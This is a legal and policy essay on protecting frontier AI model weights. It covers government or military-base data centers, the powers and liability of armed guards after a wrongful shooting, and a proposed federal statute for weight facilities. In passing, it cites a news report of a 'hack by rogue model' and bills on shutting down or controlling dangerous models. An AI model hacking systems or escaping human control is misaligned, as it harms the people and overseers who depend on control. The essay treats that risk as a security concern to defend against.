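Nevo's plan for government-owned data centers, with the Defense Department in charge of physical security, avoids several of these problems. He proposes that the Defense Department or the Energy Department first build small prototypes that run finished models but do not train new ones. The prototypes could also store a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered after training that it was dangerous enough to need SL5 protection. The government would then build full-scale sites with AI companies, chipmakers and cloud providers for tens of billions of dollars. Companies would help run these sites under partnerships like those at the Energy Department's national laboratories. Intelligence agencies would handle counterintelligence, and only vetted people needed to operate the site could enter.

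Under this plan the government would own the building, so the Defense Department could station guards at the inner door without arguing about what a lease leaves under its control. If the government also owned the servers, a thief who took a drive would be stealing government property, even if a company owned the weights on it. Even the Energy Department's contract guards could then arrest him for the theft. Owning the servers would not help against a thief who copied the weights onto his own device, although the guards could probably still arrest him for trespass.

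The Defense Department could also consider designating the site as vital to national security, so that its guards could use deadly force to prevent theft or sabotage. The designation requires a link to a defense mission, which seems plausible for a site that runs models for the armed forces but less so for one that mostly serves businesses.

The ban on contract guards at military bases exempts government-owned installations that private companies operate, and that exemption could fit Nevo's plan. It might not cover a single privately run building on an ordinary base, in which case the Defense Department would need a separate installation or its own police. If the Energy Department were in charge, it could use contract guards under section 161k, as it does at its nuclear sites. Nevo leaves open which department should lead, but the choice would determine who the guards were and when they could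 shoot.

The existing lease programs are not a first stage of this plan, because the tenants would own the data centers and the Air Force doesn't expect to use them mainly for its own work. The Army's latest offer is somewhat closer, since the Army prefers data centers that can handle classified work, but it doesn't promise to buy any of their capacity. According to Mother Jones, the Defense Department requested $30 billion for large data centers in May 2026. That might be a better start if the government would own what it built.

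### Distance, delay and the landlord

A base protects only the weights stored on it. Many AI researchers work in cities such as San Francisco and are unlikely to move to Dugway, in the Utah desert. If they keep copies of a new model at their offices, a thief can steal those instead. Serving users from a base is less of a problem, because they can reach a finished model over a network from almost anywhere, though every connection could also leak the weights.

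A base may also make hiring harder. If the fence stays where it is, every technician will need permission to enter, and foreign citizens may have particular trouble getting it. A developer could keep most of its staff elsewhere and send only a small operations team to the base. That would fit SL5 rules on physical access but would be awkward for a laboratory whose engineers are used to working directly with the machines.

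These programs don't help existing data centers. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a private site can't move it, and building a new one takes years. The Army must finish an environmental review before it signs a lease, and even on the Army's own schedule, Dugway was not due to open until fiscal year 2029. Most frontier weights will probably stay on private land for the next few years.

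The government would also have considerable power as the landlord. The National Law Review explains that leases under section 2667 normally last no more than five years and let the military revoke them at any time. The secretary of the relevant service can waive both limits after finding that this would promote national defense or the public interest. A company should insist on such a waiver before it builds, because without one it could lose the site in a dispute with the administration. Even a 50-year lease may contain termination rights, as the Air Force's leases in Alaska do.

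Federal leases also give agencies the right to inspect and require the tenant to restore the land when the lease ends, according to Doran and colleagues. Inspectors may get near the weights, so the lease should specify which rooms they can enter and who must escort them. Analysts cited by CoStar warn that a site must also fit the base's mission. If the military needed the surrounding land for a new weapons program, the data center's entrances and guard posts might have to move.

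### Neighbors and Congress

A data center on a military base can still be close to people's homes. *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that one possible site at Fort Hood is within half a mile of homes and businesses, and that some at Fort Bragg are within half a mile of civilian housing. Cook cites an August 2026 poll in which about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area. A base may be exempt from some local land-use rules, but the Army still requires bidders to plan for local opposition.

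Protests would be easier to keep away from a building inside a base than from one on a public street, because section 1382 lets a commander bar a person from the base and have him arrested if he returns. That power needs limits, since an officer could use it at a company's request against a union organizer or a critic of the company's models. The lease could require the commander to give written reasons for any such ban and to allow an appeal to someone outside the base.

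Representative Rashida Tlaib has proposed banning AI data centers on all federal land. Mother Jones reported in July 2026 that Republicans had rejected her amendment to a defense spending bill and that she had then introduced it as a separate bill. A House committee added Representative Cory Mills's provision prohibiting Chinese-built components in data centers on bases to the annual defense authorization bill. The Army called this an "unworkable standard" that would drive away more than $1.3 billion in private investment. Neither proposal addresses whether military police may guard a tenant's building, though the annual defense bill would be a sensible place to settle that.

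## Who pays or is prosecuted when a guard uses force wrongly?

When a private guard shoots someone without justification, the injured person can usually sue the guard and his employer, and the state can prosecute the guard. A state commission also makes the guard subject to the Constitution, often without the legal protection that police officers have. Federal powers can shield him from lawsuits and state prosecution, sometimes leaving the injured person with nobody to sue.

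Suppose an unarmed man climbs the fence of a weight facility at 2 a.m. to film the building for his website. A guard orders him to stop. The man threatens nobody, but he runs back toward the fence with his phone in his hand. The guard thinks the phone is a stolen drive and shoots him in the back. The man survives but will never walk again.

### An ordinary private guard

The Constitution limits what governments do, so it generally does not apply to a guard who has only a private citizen's powers. The man would sue the guard for battery under state law. The guard could not claim self-defense, because the man was running away, and outside a few states such as Texas, defense of property would not help him either.

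The company would probably have to pay, because employers are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. It may also be liable for its own carelessness if it trained the guard badly or ignored earlier complaints about him. A jury would set the damages and could add punitive damages if the conduct was bad enough.

The local prosecutor could charge the guard with aggravated assault, or with manslaughter or murder if the injured man had died. The company can pay for the guard's lawyer, but the guard would have to serve any prison sentence himself.

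### When a company guard acts for the state

Courts treat some private conduct as the government's own and call it state action. In *Griffin v. Maryland* (1964), a segregated amusement park employed a guard through a detective agency and had the sheriff deputize him. The guard ordered Black visitors off the carousel and arrested them for trespass when they refused. The Supreme Court held that this was state action because he had state authority and claimed to be using it, even though he could have done the same thing as a private citizen.

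A badge can also expose a guard to federal prosecution. In *Williams v. United States* (1951), a Florida lumber company hired a private detective to find out who was stealing from it. The detective held a special police officer's card from the city of Miami and showed his badge while beating confessions out of suspects. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction under what is now section 242 of Title 18, which makes it a federal crime to willfully violate people's rights under color of law, meaning with apparent legal authority.

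*Romanski v. Detroit Entertainment* (2005) applied the same idea to a company's own security staff. Guards at a Detroit casino detained a 72-year-old woman who had picked up a five-cent token left at a slot machine. Michigan had licensed one of the guards as a private security police officer, which gave her the same arrest powers as the police while she was on duty on casino property. A federal appeals court held that those powers made her a state actor. It allowed $600,000 of the $875,000 in punitive damages a jury had awarded, although the detained woman's actual losses were less than $300.

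Guards with narrower powers may not count as state actors. In *Wade v. Byles* (1996), another appeals court found that an armed guard in a Chicago public housing building was not a state actor. The guard could detain trespassers only until the police came. North Carolina's company police would very likely count as state actors. Virginia's registered armed officers are harder to classify, because they have some arrest power but lack most other police powers.

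If the guard in the example is a state actor, the man can also sue him under section 1983 of Title 42, a civil rights law that allows suits against anyone who violates a person's constitutional rights under color of state law. If the man wins, he can usually recover his lawyer's fees. Most federal appeals courts hold a company liable under section 1983 only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, but state law would still hold it liable for the guard's battery.

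### The constitutional test for deadly force

In *Tennessee v. Garner*, a Memphis police officer shot a 15-year-old burglar who was climbing a fence to escape. The officer was reasonably sure the boy was unarmed. The Supreme Court ruled that police may shoot a fleeing suspect only if they have probable cause to believe he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury, and that they must warn him first where feasible. The guard in the example warned the man but had no reason to think him dangerous, so the shooting violated the Constitution if the Constitution applied to the guard.

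Many cases are less clear, and in those a court asks whether the force was objectively reasonable. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts must consider the totality of the circumstances. An officer had stepped onto the doorsill of a car as it began to pull away from a traffic stop, and then shot the driver. The Court rejected the lower courts' approach of looking only at the moment when the officer was in danger.

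*Barnes* can help or hurt a guard. If an alarm had warned him ten minutes earlier that armed men were on the site, a court would take that into account. It could also consider any failure to warn before firing. The ruling left open whether an officer's own part in creating the danger counts against him, which would matter if a guard stepped in front of a fleeing truck and then shot the driver.

### Whether the guard gets qualified immunity

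A police officer who violates the Constitution often pays no damages, because qualified immunity protects him unless clearly established law prohibited what he did. In March 2026, the Supreme Court applied this immunity to a Vermont officer who had used a painful wristlock to remove a protester from the state capitol (Bloomberg Government, *Justices Reverse Appeals Court on Qualified Immunity for Officer*, 2026).

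A company's guard may not get the qualified immunity that protects public officials, even with a state commission. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997), a prisoner sued guards at a privately run Tennessee prison, claiming they had put restraints on him too tightly. The Supreme Court refused the guards immunity by five votes to four. The usual argument for immunity is that officials who fear lawsuits will be too timid. The majority thought competition would correct this in a private firm, since a company with timid guards could lose its contract to a better one. It also reasoned that the firm could buy insurance and reward good work with higher pay.

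*Filarsky v. Delia* (2012) reached the opposite result. A California city had hired a private lawyer to help investigate a firefighter suspected of faking an illness. The Court unanimously held that the lawyer could claim the same immunity as the city officials he worked closely with, because otherwise he could have been the only one to pay for their joint actions.

A response force at a weight facility looks much more like the prison in *Richardson*. The company would recruit, pay and command the guards, and public officials would rarely be present. But an AI company does not compete for a government contract to guard its own building, so the competitive pressure that the majority relied on would be weaker. A commissioned guard who joins a police operation under a police commander would have a better claim to qualified immunity under *Filarsky*.

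In the example, qualified immunity would probably not protect even a police officer, because such a shooting has been clearly forbidden since *Garner* was decided in 1985. The immunity matters more if the shooter mistook the phone for a gun. A police officer might then get the case dismissed before trial, while a guard without immunity would have a jury decide whether the mistake was reasonable.

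### Federal powers and damages suits

Section 1983 covers people who act under state law, and Congress has passed no equivalent for those who act under federal law. In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), the Supreme Court filled part of this gap by letting a man sue federal narcotics agents who had searched his home and arrested him without a warrant. By 1980 the Court had allowed two more kinds of claim, for sex discrimination in a congressional office and for poor medical care in a federal prison, and it has allowed no others since.

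The U.S. Supreme Court made new *Bivens* claims almost impossible in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022). An innkeeper accused a Border Patrol agent of using excessive force on his property, much as the plaintiff in *Bivens* had accused the narcotics agents, but the Court refused to let him sue for damages. A court must now refuse if a case differs meaningfully from the three earlier ones and there is any reason to think Congress is better placed to create a remedy. An internal complaint procedure can be reason enough, even if the injured person cannot take part in it or appeal. *Goldey v. Fields* (2025) applied the same approach to a prisoner who said federal prison officers had beaten him.

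These rules can prevent an injured person from bringing a lawsuit that he could have brought against a local officer. In 2016 a Marshals Service task force near Atlanta shot and killed Jamarion Robinson, 26, while trying to arrest him. Officers said he had pointed a gun at them. They threw a stun device to see whether he would react, and he did not. A neighbor's video recorded another burst of gunfire about 20 seconds later.

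His mother sued, and in 2022 a federal appeals court held that qualified immunity did not protect two of the officers if they kept firing after he was unconscious. One of them, Daniel Doyle, was a county detective working on the task force. The trial court had dismissed her section 1983 claim because the task force acted under federal law, and she had not challenged that ruling in her first appeal. In *Monteria Najuda Robinson v. William Sauls* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit then followed *Egbert* and refused her a *Bivens* claim, so she lost. If Doyle had gone to the apartment only as a county detective, she could probably have taken her claim against him to a jury.

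If the Marshals Service had deputized the guard in the example, the Constitution would bind him, but the man he shot would almost certainly have no constitutional claim for damages against him.

### Suing the United States

The main substitute is the Federal Tort Claims Act, a 1946 law that lets people sue the United States for many wrongs that its employees commit at work. The law of the state where the injury happened determines what counts as a wrong. A judge decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. If the employee was acting within the scope of his job, the injured person generally cannot sue him under state law.

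The act excludes most claims for assault and battery. After federal agents raided the wrong homes in Illinois in 1973, Congress made an exception for "investigative or law enforcement officers". The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Federal Tort Claims Act* explains that people can now sue the government over six kinds of deliberate wrong by such officers. These are officers with legal power to search, seize evidence or make arrests for federal offenses. A Federal Protective Service officer is clearly one, so if he had shot the man at the fence, the man could sue the government for battery.

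The government still has defenses, though the Supreme Court rejected one in June 2025. In a case over an FBI raid on the wrong house, the Court ruled unanimously that the government cannot escape liability by arguing that its agents were furthering federal policy and complying with federal law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025). The Court also held that the exception for law enforcement officers does not override the act's other limits, according to SCOTUSblog's *Martin v. United States*. One of those limits protects the government from claims about choices that the law leaves to its officials' judgment. That limit should not cover a shot that the officer's own rules forbade, but it might defeat a claim that the government posted too few officers at the site or trained them for the wrong threats.

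It is harder to say whether the act covers a deputized company guard. The act covers people who work for a federal agency in an official capacity, even temporarily and without pay, but it excludes contractors. The government could argue that the guard was protecting a company's property on the company's orders, and the company could reply that he was acting as a deputy marshal. If the government is right, the guard and the company are liable under state law, as they would be without the deputation. If the company is right, the man cannot sue the guard for battery and would have to sue the United States instead. He may have to spend years in court over whom he can sue before a judge considers the shooting.

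### Federal contractors

People injured by a federal contractor's guards have a surer remedy, which is to sue under state law. The Supreme Court has refused to allow *Bivens* suits against a company that ran a federal halfway house (*Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko*, 2001) or against employees of a private federal prison (*Minneci v. Pollard*, 2012), but in *Minneci* it reasoned that prisoners could sue those employees under state law instead. If a contract guard with section 161k powers shot the man at the fence, the man could sue the guard and the contractor in the same way. The taxpayer might still pay, since under some contracts the government reimburses the contractor for such judgments.

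Government contractors can sometimes share the government's protection from liability. In *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a family sued a contractor whose work on the Missouri River had washed away part of their land. The Supreme Court held that the contractor was not liable for doing what the government had validly authorized it to do.

Two rulings in 2026 kept this protection narrow. In one, a private detention company accused of forcing immigrants to work for $1 a day wanted to appeal as soon as a trial judge rejected its *Yearsley* defense. The Supreme Court refused because *Yearsley* provides, in Justice Elena Kagan's words, "a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable*, 2026). A contractor that loses the argument early must therefore go through a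 trial before it can appeal.

The other case arose at a military base in Afghanistan, where a contractor's worker carried out a suicide bombing that wounded an American soldier. The soldier sued the contractor for negligence under state law. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. It held that the federal interest in combat decisions displaces state law only where the contractor's conduct "can fairly be treated as the military's own conduct or decision". Since a contractor that disobeyed its instructions in a war zone could not avoid the suit on this ground, one that guards a server hall in Ohio is unlikely to avoid a similar suit.

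The contractor's defense therefore depends heavily on the government's orders. Energy Department rules do not let guards shoot a fleeing trespasser, so the department's contractor could hardly claim that the government had authorized the shot in the example. The contractor would have a better case if the guard had shot a thief running away with plutonium, because the rules allow that. Even then, the injured person could argue that the rules only permitted the guard to shoot and did not order him to do so.

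An AI company that guards its own building under state law is not doing the government's work, so it would have no *Yearsley* defense. Being listed as critical infrastructure would not by itself change that.

### National Guard members

If the guard is a soldier, the answer depends on who commands him and what powers he has. On state active duty he acts under state law, so a person he injures can sue him under section 1983. The soldier can claim qualified immunity, as police officers can. The state may be immune unless it has agreed to such suits. After Ohio National Guard members killed four students at Kent State University in 1970, the Supreme Court let the families' suits against state officials and Guard officers proceed. The state settled for $675,000 in 1979.

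A Guard member on Title 32 duty is still under the governor's command, so section 1983 probably applies to him too. But the Federal Tort Claims Act treats most Title 32 duty as federal employment, which can protect him from an ordinary battery suit and make the United States the defendant instead.

For a deliberate shooting, though, the man can recover under the act only if the soldier counts as a law enforcement officer. A soldier under federal command who is ordered to stand at the fence and report what he sees may have no power to arrest anyone for a federal offense. If he has none, the act's exclusion for battery applies. Section 1983 does not cover him because he acts under federal law, and a *Bivens* suit would almost certainly fail. The man could then be left to ask the Army for compensation or Congress for a private bill. Military police whom the defense secretary has designated under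 section 2672 have arrest powers, so their victims probably have a better chance of recovering.

### When a state can prosecute

A state can prosecute ordinary guards and those with state commissions. Federal officers have a further defense under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law prevail over state law. In 1889 Deputy Marshal David Neagle was guarding Justice Stephen Field in California when David Terry, a former judge who held a grudge, struck Field. Neagle shot and killed Terry, who turned out to be unarmed. California charged Neagle with murder, but the Supreme Court held in *In re Neagle* (1890) that the state could not try him, because federal law authorized him to protect Field and he had done no more than was "necessary and proper".

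Georgia prosecutors faced this defense in the Robinson case. In 2021, a grand jury indicted task force members Eric Heinze, a Marshals Service employee, and Kristopher Hutchens, a deputized local police officer, for murder and other crimes. In *Georgia v. Heinze* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia held that Hutchens had acted as both a state and a federal officer, so both men could have the case heard in federal court. The court dismissed the charges in July 2026.

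Under that ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *State of Georgia v. Eric A. Heinze and Kristopher L. Hutchens* (2026), the officer must first offer evidence that federal law authorized what he was doing and that he did no more than was necessary and proper. The court asked whether he believed his actions were justified and whether that belief was reasonable, although some courts ask only whether it was reasonable. The state must then produce evidence of a real factual dispute on either point. Allegations are not enough, nor is proof of an honest mistake or a botched operation.

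Deputized officers can win under this test even if the person they killed was unarmed. In *Michigan v. Keely* (2025), a federal judge in the Western District of Michigan dismissed charges against a state police officer on another Marshals Service task force who had hit a fleeing man with a car and killed him. A deputized company guard would cite both decisions, but a court might be less willing to find that federal law authorized him to protect a company's property.

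The immunity has limits. Bannon, of the Brennan Center for Justice, cites a 1906 case that closely resembles the example, in which soldiers shot a man accused of stealing from a federal arsenal in Pennsylvania. Several witnesses said the man had already been captured. The Supreme Court let the state prosecute because, if the witnesses were right, the soldier who fired the fatal shot was not performing a federal duty. In the early 1990s, an FBI sniper killed an unarmed woman during a standoff at Ruby Ridge, Idaho. A federal court later let Idaho prosecute him, but the state then dropped the case, according to CBS News.

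The guard's account of what he saw may therefore decide the case. If he admits that he fired to stop a theft, he should lose the immunity, because the Justice Department's policy lets deputies use deadly force only to protect life. If he testifies that he took the phone for a gun, the state needs evidence that contradicts him, such as camera footage or another guard's testimony. The company controls much of that evidence. Federal investigators may also withhold their files from the state, a problem that Lawfare raises in discussing a killing by a federal agent in Minnesota.

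A state that cannot prosecute has to rely on the Justice Department, which can still bring charges under section 242. The department would have to prove that the guard acted willfully, which is difficult when he claims to have made a mistake. It also approved his deputation and may not want to draw attention to that. It declined to open an investigation in the Robinson case, according to *Judge dismisses case against officers charged in man's 2016 death in Fulton* (Silva and Nettles, 2026).

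Courts have not settled whether a federal contractor's guard can claim this immunity. The reasoning in *Neagle* is about protecting federal work, which contractors also do, but the case concerned a federal officer. A guard acting under a federal officer's direction may at least be able to move his case to federal court.

### Comparing the outcomes

The table applies these rules to the shooting at the fence.

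| Guard's status | Whom the injured man can sue | Main protection for the guard | State prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary private guard | Guard and company, under state law | State-law defenses, such as self-defense | Yes |
| State-commissioned company officer | Guard, under section 1983 and state law; company, under state law | Probably no qualified immunity | Yes |
| Special deputy marshal | United States if he counts as its employee; otherwise guard and company, under state law | *Bivens* suits nearly closed; no personal battery suit if he is a federal employee | Only if he fails the *Neagle* test |
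| Federal contractor's guard | Guard and contractor, under state law | *Yearsley*, if the government authorized the shot | Probably; immunity unsettled |
| Federal officer | United States | *Bivens* suits nearly closed; no personal battery suit | Only if he fails the *Neagle* test |
| Guard member, state active duty | Soldier, under section 1983; sometimes the state | Qualified immunity | Yes, subject to state law |
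| Guard member, Title 32 | Probably the soldier, under section 1983; perhaps the United States | Qualified immunity; often no personal battery suit | Probably; immunity unsettled |
| Guard member, Title 10 | United States, but only if the soldier has law enforcement powers | *Bivens* suits nearly closed; no personal battery suit | Only if he fails the *Neagle* test |

A person wrongly shot by a guard has the worst chance of compensation if the shooter was a soldier under federal command who had no arrest powers. If the shooter was a special deputy, the victim may eventually be paid, but only after a dispute over who employed the deputy. The claim is simpler if the shooter was an ordinary private guard, because the company is liable under familiar rules and an AI developer can probably afford the damages.

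A company guard commissioned by the state faces the most legal risk. He must obey the same constitutional limits as the police, probably without their immunity, and both state and federal prosecutors can charge him. That risk might make him hesitate when someone in the dark turns toward him holding something. The company can insure him and promise in writing to pay any damages, but it cannot protect him from a criminal trial.

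Federal status would reduce that fear but not remove it. The case against Heinze and Hutchens lasted nearly five years from indictment to dismissal. In Minnesota, prosecutors charged a federal immigration agent in April 2026 with pointing his gun at two people in a car. The latest account, *Minnesota ICE Agent Assault Case Centres on Road Rage Allegations* in International Business Times UK, reports that the judge is still deciding which court should hear the case.

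Some hesitation is also desirable. The law is meant to make a guard pause before he shoots a man running away with a phone, and it already lets every guard in the table fire at a raider who is shooting at him. More legal protection would matter mostly in the uncertain cases between those two. In those cases the government can protect the guard and still let the injured person be compensated, as Congress did for armed airline pilots when it let passengers sue the United States instead.

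## What would a statute for guards of model weights have to say?

No existing route gives guards at a private weight facility weapons, arrest authority and workable rules on force all at once. Congress could write a law that does, and could take much of the wording from the laws on nuclear plants, the oil reserve and armed pilots. It would need to do more original work to create a federal crime of entering such a facility and to decide when guards may shoot to protect something that people can copy.

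### Which weights and sites qualify

The law must first define weights. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from Representative Jay Obernolte, defines an AI model as the set of parameter values or weights that make up a particular mathematical function. That definition is clear, but a thief doesn't need an exact copy. Engineers can shrink a model by storing each number less precisely, and a copy a quarter of the original size may keep most of its abilities. The statute should therefore cover any part or altered version of the weights from which someone could recover most of the model's abilities, along with the decryption keys.

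Congress could choose among three triggers for coverage.

| Trigger | Best case for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Companies can measure it, and it leaves little to argue about | Better methods produce the same abilities with less computing |
| Tested capability | It follows the danger that justifies armed guards | Tests take time and can miss abilities |
| Official finding | Officials can use secret intelligence and cover unusual cases | Officials can favor or punish particular companies |

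These triggers would work best in sequence. A computing threshold, such as the 10^26 operations in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, would determine which models companies must register. Government testers would then examine each registered model, and an official would make a written finding. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar process for mandatory security standards. Developers would register their models and assess themselves, the government would assign each model to a risk tier, and inspectors would check the developer's security plan.

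For the finding, Congress could adapt a definition from an amendment filed under Representative Bob Latta's name in June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The definition covers AI that could substantially facilitate the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons, disrupt critical infrastructure, or weaken people's ability to oversee or control it. The part about weapons is the most useful for justifying an armed force because it connects a theft to possible deaths. Loss of human control is also a serious concern, but guards can do little about it.

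Guarding one site achieves little if an engineer keeps another copy of the weights on a laptop. As a condition of designation, the statute should require the company to list every place that holds a usable copy, and either protect each copy to the same standard or delete it. This would also limit the number of sites with armed guards.

### Who decides, and how a site leaves the list

The 2026 bills tend to favor the Department of Homeland Security. Senator Cotton's drone bill, S. 4380, would have it choose the sites. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the department, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, order leading developers to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Homeland Security knows critical infrastructure well, but the Commerce Department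 has a center that tests AI models, and the Energy Department has decades of experience with armed contract guards.

A reasonable division of authority would have Commerce decide which models qualify and Energy approve the sites and guards. The attorney general would approve the rules on arrests and force, as he does for section 161k guards. The drawback is delay, as when nuclear plants waited four years for the guidelines that brought section 161A into effect. S. 4380 gives Homeland Security 180 days to write regulations and set up a certification program, but has no fallback if the department is late. A better statute would include simple interim rules that take effect on a fixed date.

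Each designation should end after two years unless the agency renews it. The agency should end it earlier if the company deletes or publishes the weights, or if comparable models become freely available. The agency should also be able to suspend the guards' powers immediately for misconduct.

When a designation ends, federal law stops overriding state weapons bans, so a guard in California could immediately be committing a crime by keeping large magazines that had been legal the day before. The statute should allow perhaps 30 days to hand over such weapons, except after misconduct, when the agency should collect them at once. For machine guns, it would be simplest if the government owned them and lent them to the site.

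### Certifying and testing the guards

Section 161A requires a fingerprint check to find out whether a guard may legally have a gun. This check is too weak for a site that foreign intelligence services may target, because it won't reveal that a guard has large debts or a relative under pressure abroad. Congress should authorize a government background investigation like the one for a security clearance. It would have to do so expressly, because such investigations are normally for people who need classified information.

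The statute could take its training requirements from the oil reserve's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, which cover legal authority, tactics for acting alone and in a group, the use of firearms and nondeadly weapons, driving, and first aid. Under those rules, a guard who keeps failing the shooting test after remedial training may not carry a gun or make arrests. At a weight facility, guards should also practice cutting the building's outside network connections and recognizing the equipment that stores weights.

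A statute on weights should require mock attacks, because classroom training and target practice don't show whether a force can stop a raid. Congress requires mock attacks at nuclear plants at least once every three years. Sites that hold weights should face them at least as often, with attackers whom the company doesn't choose or pay. A company whose site fails should face fines and, after a second failure, an order to move the weights elsewhere. The guards should stay armed, because disarming them would leave the site weaker.

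### Weapons

Section 161A is the obvious model because it already covers private employers. Its text in the U.S. Code overrides the machine gun ban in 18 U.S.C. 922(o), federal restrictions on transporting, selling and importing such weapons, and state and local bans. If Congress overrode only 922(o), guards might be allowed to hold a weapon that nobody could legally deliver to them.

However, a weight facility may not need machine guns. NRC rules let a nuclear plant apply for "stand-alone preemption authority", which frees it from certain gun laws without giving it machine guns. The same authority would suit an AI company in a state that bans semiautomatic rifles or large magazines. Machine guns are easier to justify at a remote site that expects a military-style raid than at a laboratory in San Francisco, where stray rounds could hit people in the next building. Preemption alone should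 therefore be the normal grant, and a company that wants more should have to show from its mock attacks why ordinary rifles aren't enough.

For drones, Congress could start with a smaller power than the one in S. 4380. The Biden administration's *Domestic Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems National Action Plan Legislative Proposal* (2022) would have let owners of airports and critical infrastructure use equipment to detect, identify and track drones. Tracking a drone can help police find its operator, without the risk of dropping wreckage on a road. Congress could add the power to bring drones down once the government has tested the equipment for it near the site.

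### A crime of entering, and the power to arrest

Suppose a man with bolt cutters climbs the fence of a weight facility but has not yet taken anything or touched a computer. The main federal laws on trade secrets and computer crime do not make his entry a crime in itself. 18 U.S.C. 1832 punishes people who steal or copy trade secrets or knowingly possess stolen ones, and section 1831 sets heavier penalties if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government. Section 1030, the computer-crime law, mainly covers unauthorized access to computers and damage to them.

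All three laws also cover attempts, but a prosecutor would need evidence of what the intruder intended, and a man with bolt cutters may have come to steal copper cable. The sabotage laws don't solve the problem either, because they require intent to harm the national defense, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) pointed out in a letter to a nuclear industry group. So a guard with federal arrest authority might have no federal offense to arrest the man for and would have to rely on state trespass law and whatever arrest power the state gives guards.

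The nuclear industry had the same problem for decades. In that 1980 letter, the commission's chairman, John Ahearne, called a federal trespass law for nuclear facilities "far-reaching" and wanted more evidence that it was needed. By the late 1980s the NRC was asking Congress to make it a federal crime to bring weapons or explosives into these facilities without permission, according to the Federal Register. Until Congress did so in 2005, only states could prosecute someone for bringing a weapon into a private plant.

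Even that law has done less than it might have. The 2005 change, in section 2278a of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, extended a section on trespass to privately owned plants that the NRC licenses. But the offense in the NRC's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations covers bringing in weapons, explosives and other dangerous items, so an unarmed man who climbs a private plant's fence might not violate it. The Energy Department's one-sentence rule for its own sites, *Trespass* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1993), simply prohibits unauthorized entry.

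A statute on weights should follow the Energy Department's approach. Anyone who knowingly entered the fenced and posted part of a designated site without permission, or tried to, would commit a misdemeanor with a maximum sentence of one year. The offense would become a felony if the person carried a weapon or explosives, or intended to steal weights or damage the equipment that runs them. Federal law similarly makes it a felony to enter a bank intending to steal from it, even if the intruder takes nothing.

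Whether the statute grades an offense as a felony or a misdemeanor affects when guards can make an arrest, because federal arrest powers usually cover a misdemeanor only if the guard witnesses it. Climbing the fence while armed would be a felony, so if a guard at one gate sees a man do it, a colleague on the other side of the site can arrest him.

Warning signs would make the offense fair to people who wander in, but they might also show attackers where the weights are. Congress could reduce this risk by applying the misdemeanor to all large data centers, so that the signs at a designated site would look like those at other large data centers. But this would make the federal crime much broader, and prosecutors could use it against protesters who have nothing to do with AI models.

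The arrest clause should list the entry offense, trade-secret theft, economic espionage, computer crime, arson and the use of explosives. The statute should also make it a federal crime to assault a certified guard, because the existing law on assaulting federal officers may not cover company employees. Guards would have to promptly hand anyone they arrest over to the FBI or local police. Like the guards at the oil reserve, they should ordinarily not question the person, except to deal with an immediate danger such as a bomb.

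The clause should leave suspected leaks by employees to the FBI unless a guard catches someone removing weights. It also shouldn't cover photography from a public road. Section 2278b, a 1956 law on nuclear installations, is a sensible model because it restricts photographs by people on the property and from aircraft, but not by someone standing outside the fence. A similar rule would give police a reason to look for the operator of a drone that filmed the guard posts.

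### Approaches, transport and pursuit

The simplest rule would limit the guards' powers to the land inside the fence. Neighbors and local police would know exactly where those powers ended, but the guards could not stop raiders from cutting power at a substation across the road. The Federal Protective Service's flexible power to work outside a building is too vague for a company's guards, as the dispute in Portland suggests. A better option would be for each designation to include a map marking the access roads and any outside equipment whose loss would shut the site down. The agency could consult the landowners and the police first.

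The powers should also cover shipments of weights between designated sites. The company would tell the agency and state police about a shipment shortly before it left, so that a highway patrol officer who saw men with rifles around a truck would know who they were.

Pursuit is harder to legislate. Section 161k's limit to suspects in "direct flight" sets no distance. If guards had to stop at the fence, a thief in a waiting car would escape them in seconds, but company employees chasing a car through a suburb could easily kill a bystander. The statute could let guards follow a fleeing suspect until police took over, as long as they didn't lose contact, and forbid them to shoot at a moving vehicle except to save a life.

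### Whether weights resemble nuclear material

An AI company may ask for the same rule that lets Energy Department guards shoot to prevent the theft of nuclear material. The strongest argument for it is that stealing weights could do grave and irreversible harm. Police can recover stolen plutonium until somebody uses it, but nobody can recall weights that a thief has copied to servers in several countries. If the model can help people make biological weapons, the danger may last as long as the copies do. This argument supports using force while the weights are still in the building, but not shooting a thief who has already sent the file out.

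The argument also depends on who else has the model. A few kilograms of plutonium are dangerous no matter who else has some, but a stolen copy of a model adds little danger if a rival has published a comparable one or the thief's government already has a copy. A guard can't know this during a theft, so an official would have to decide beforehand whether losing the model would be dangerous enough to justify force. The official would also have to review that decision often, because the case for force weakens each time a similar model becomes public.

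Stealing model weights would also lead to deaths less directly than stealing plutonium, which is the hardest ingredient of a bomb to get. A stolen model still has to run on expensive hardware and reach someone with the materials and skill for an attack. Each step gives police or intelligence agencies another chance to intervene, so shooting a thief at the fence is less likely to be the only way to save lives.

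Guards may also not know whether the person they are shooting at is carrying weights. Radiation detectors at an exit can pick up nuclear material, but no comparable device detects weights. A drive that holds weights looks like any other drive, and in the dark a guard could mistake a phone for one. Mistaken shootings would therefore be more common than at a plutonium vault.

The biggest difference from plutonium is that a company can often make stolen weights useless from a distance. If the drives hold only encrypted data and the key is in a separate device, an alarm can trigger that device to erase the key. The thief then has data that nobody can read, and the company can restore the model from a backup elsewhere.

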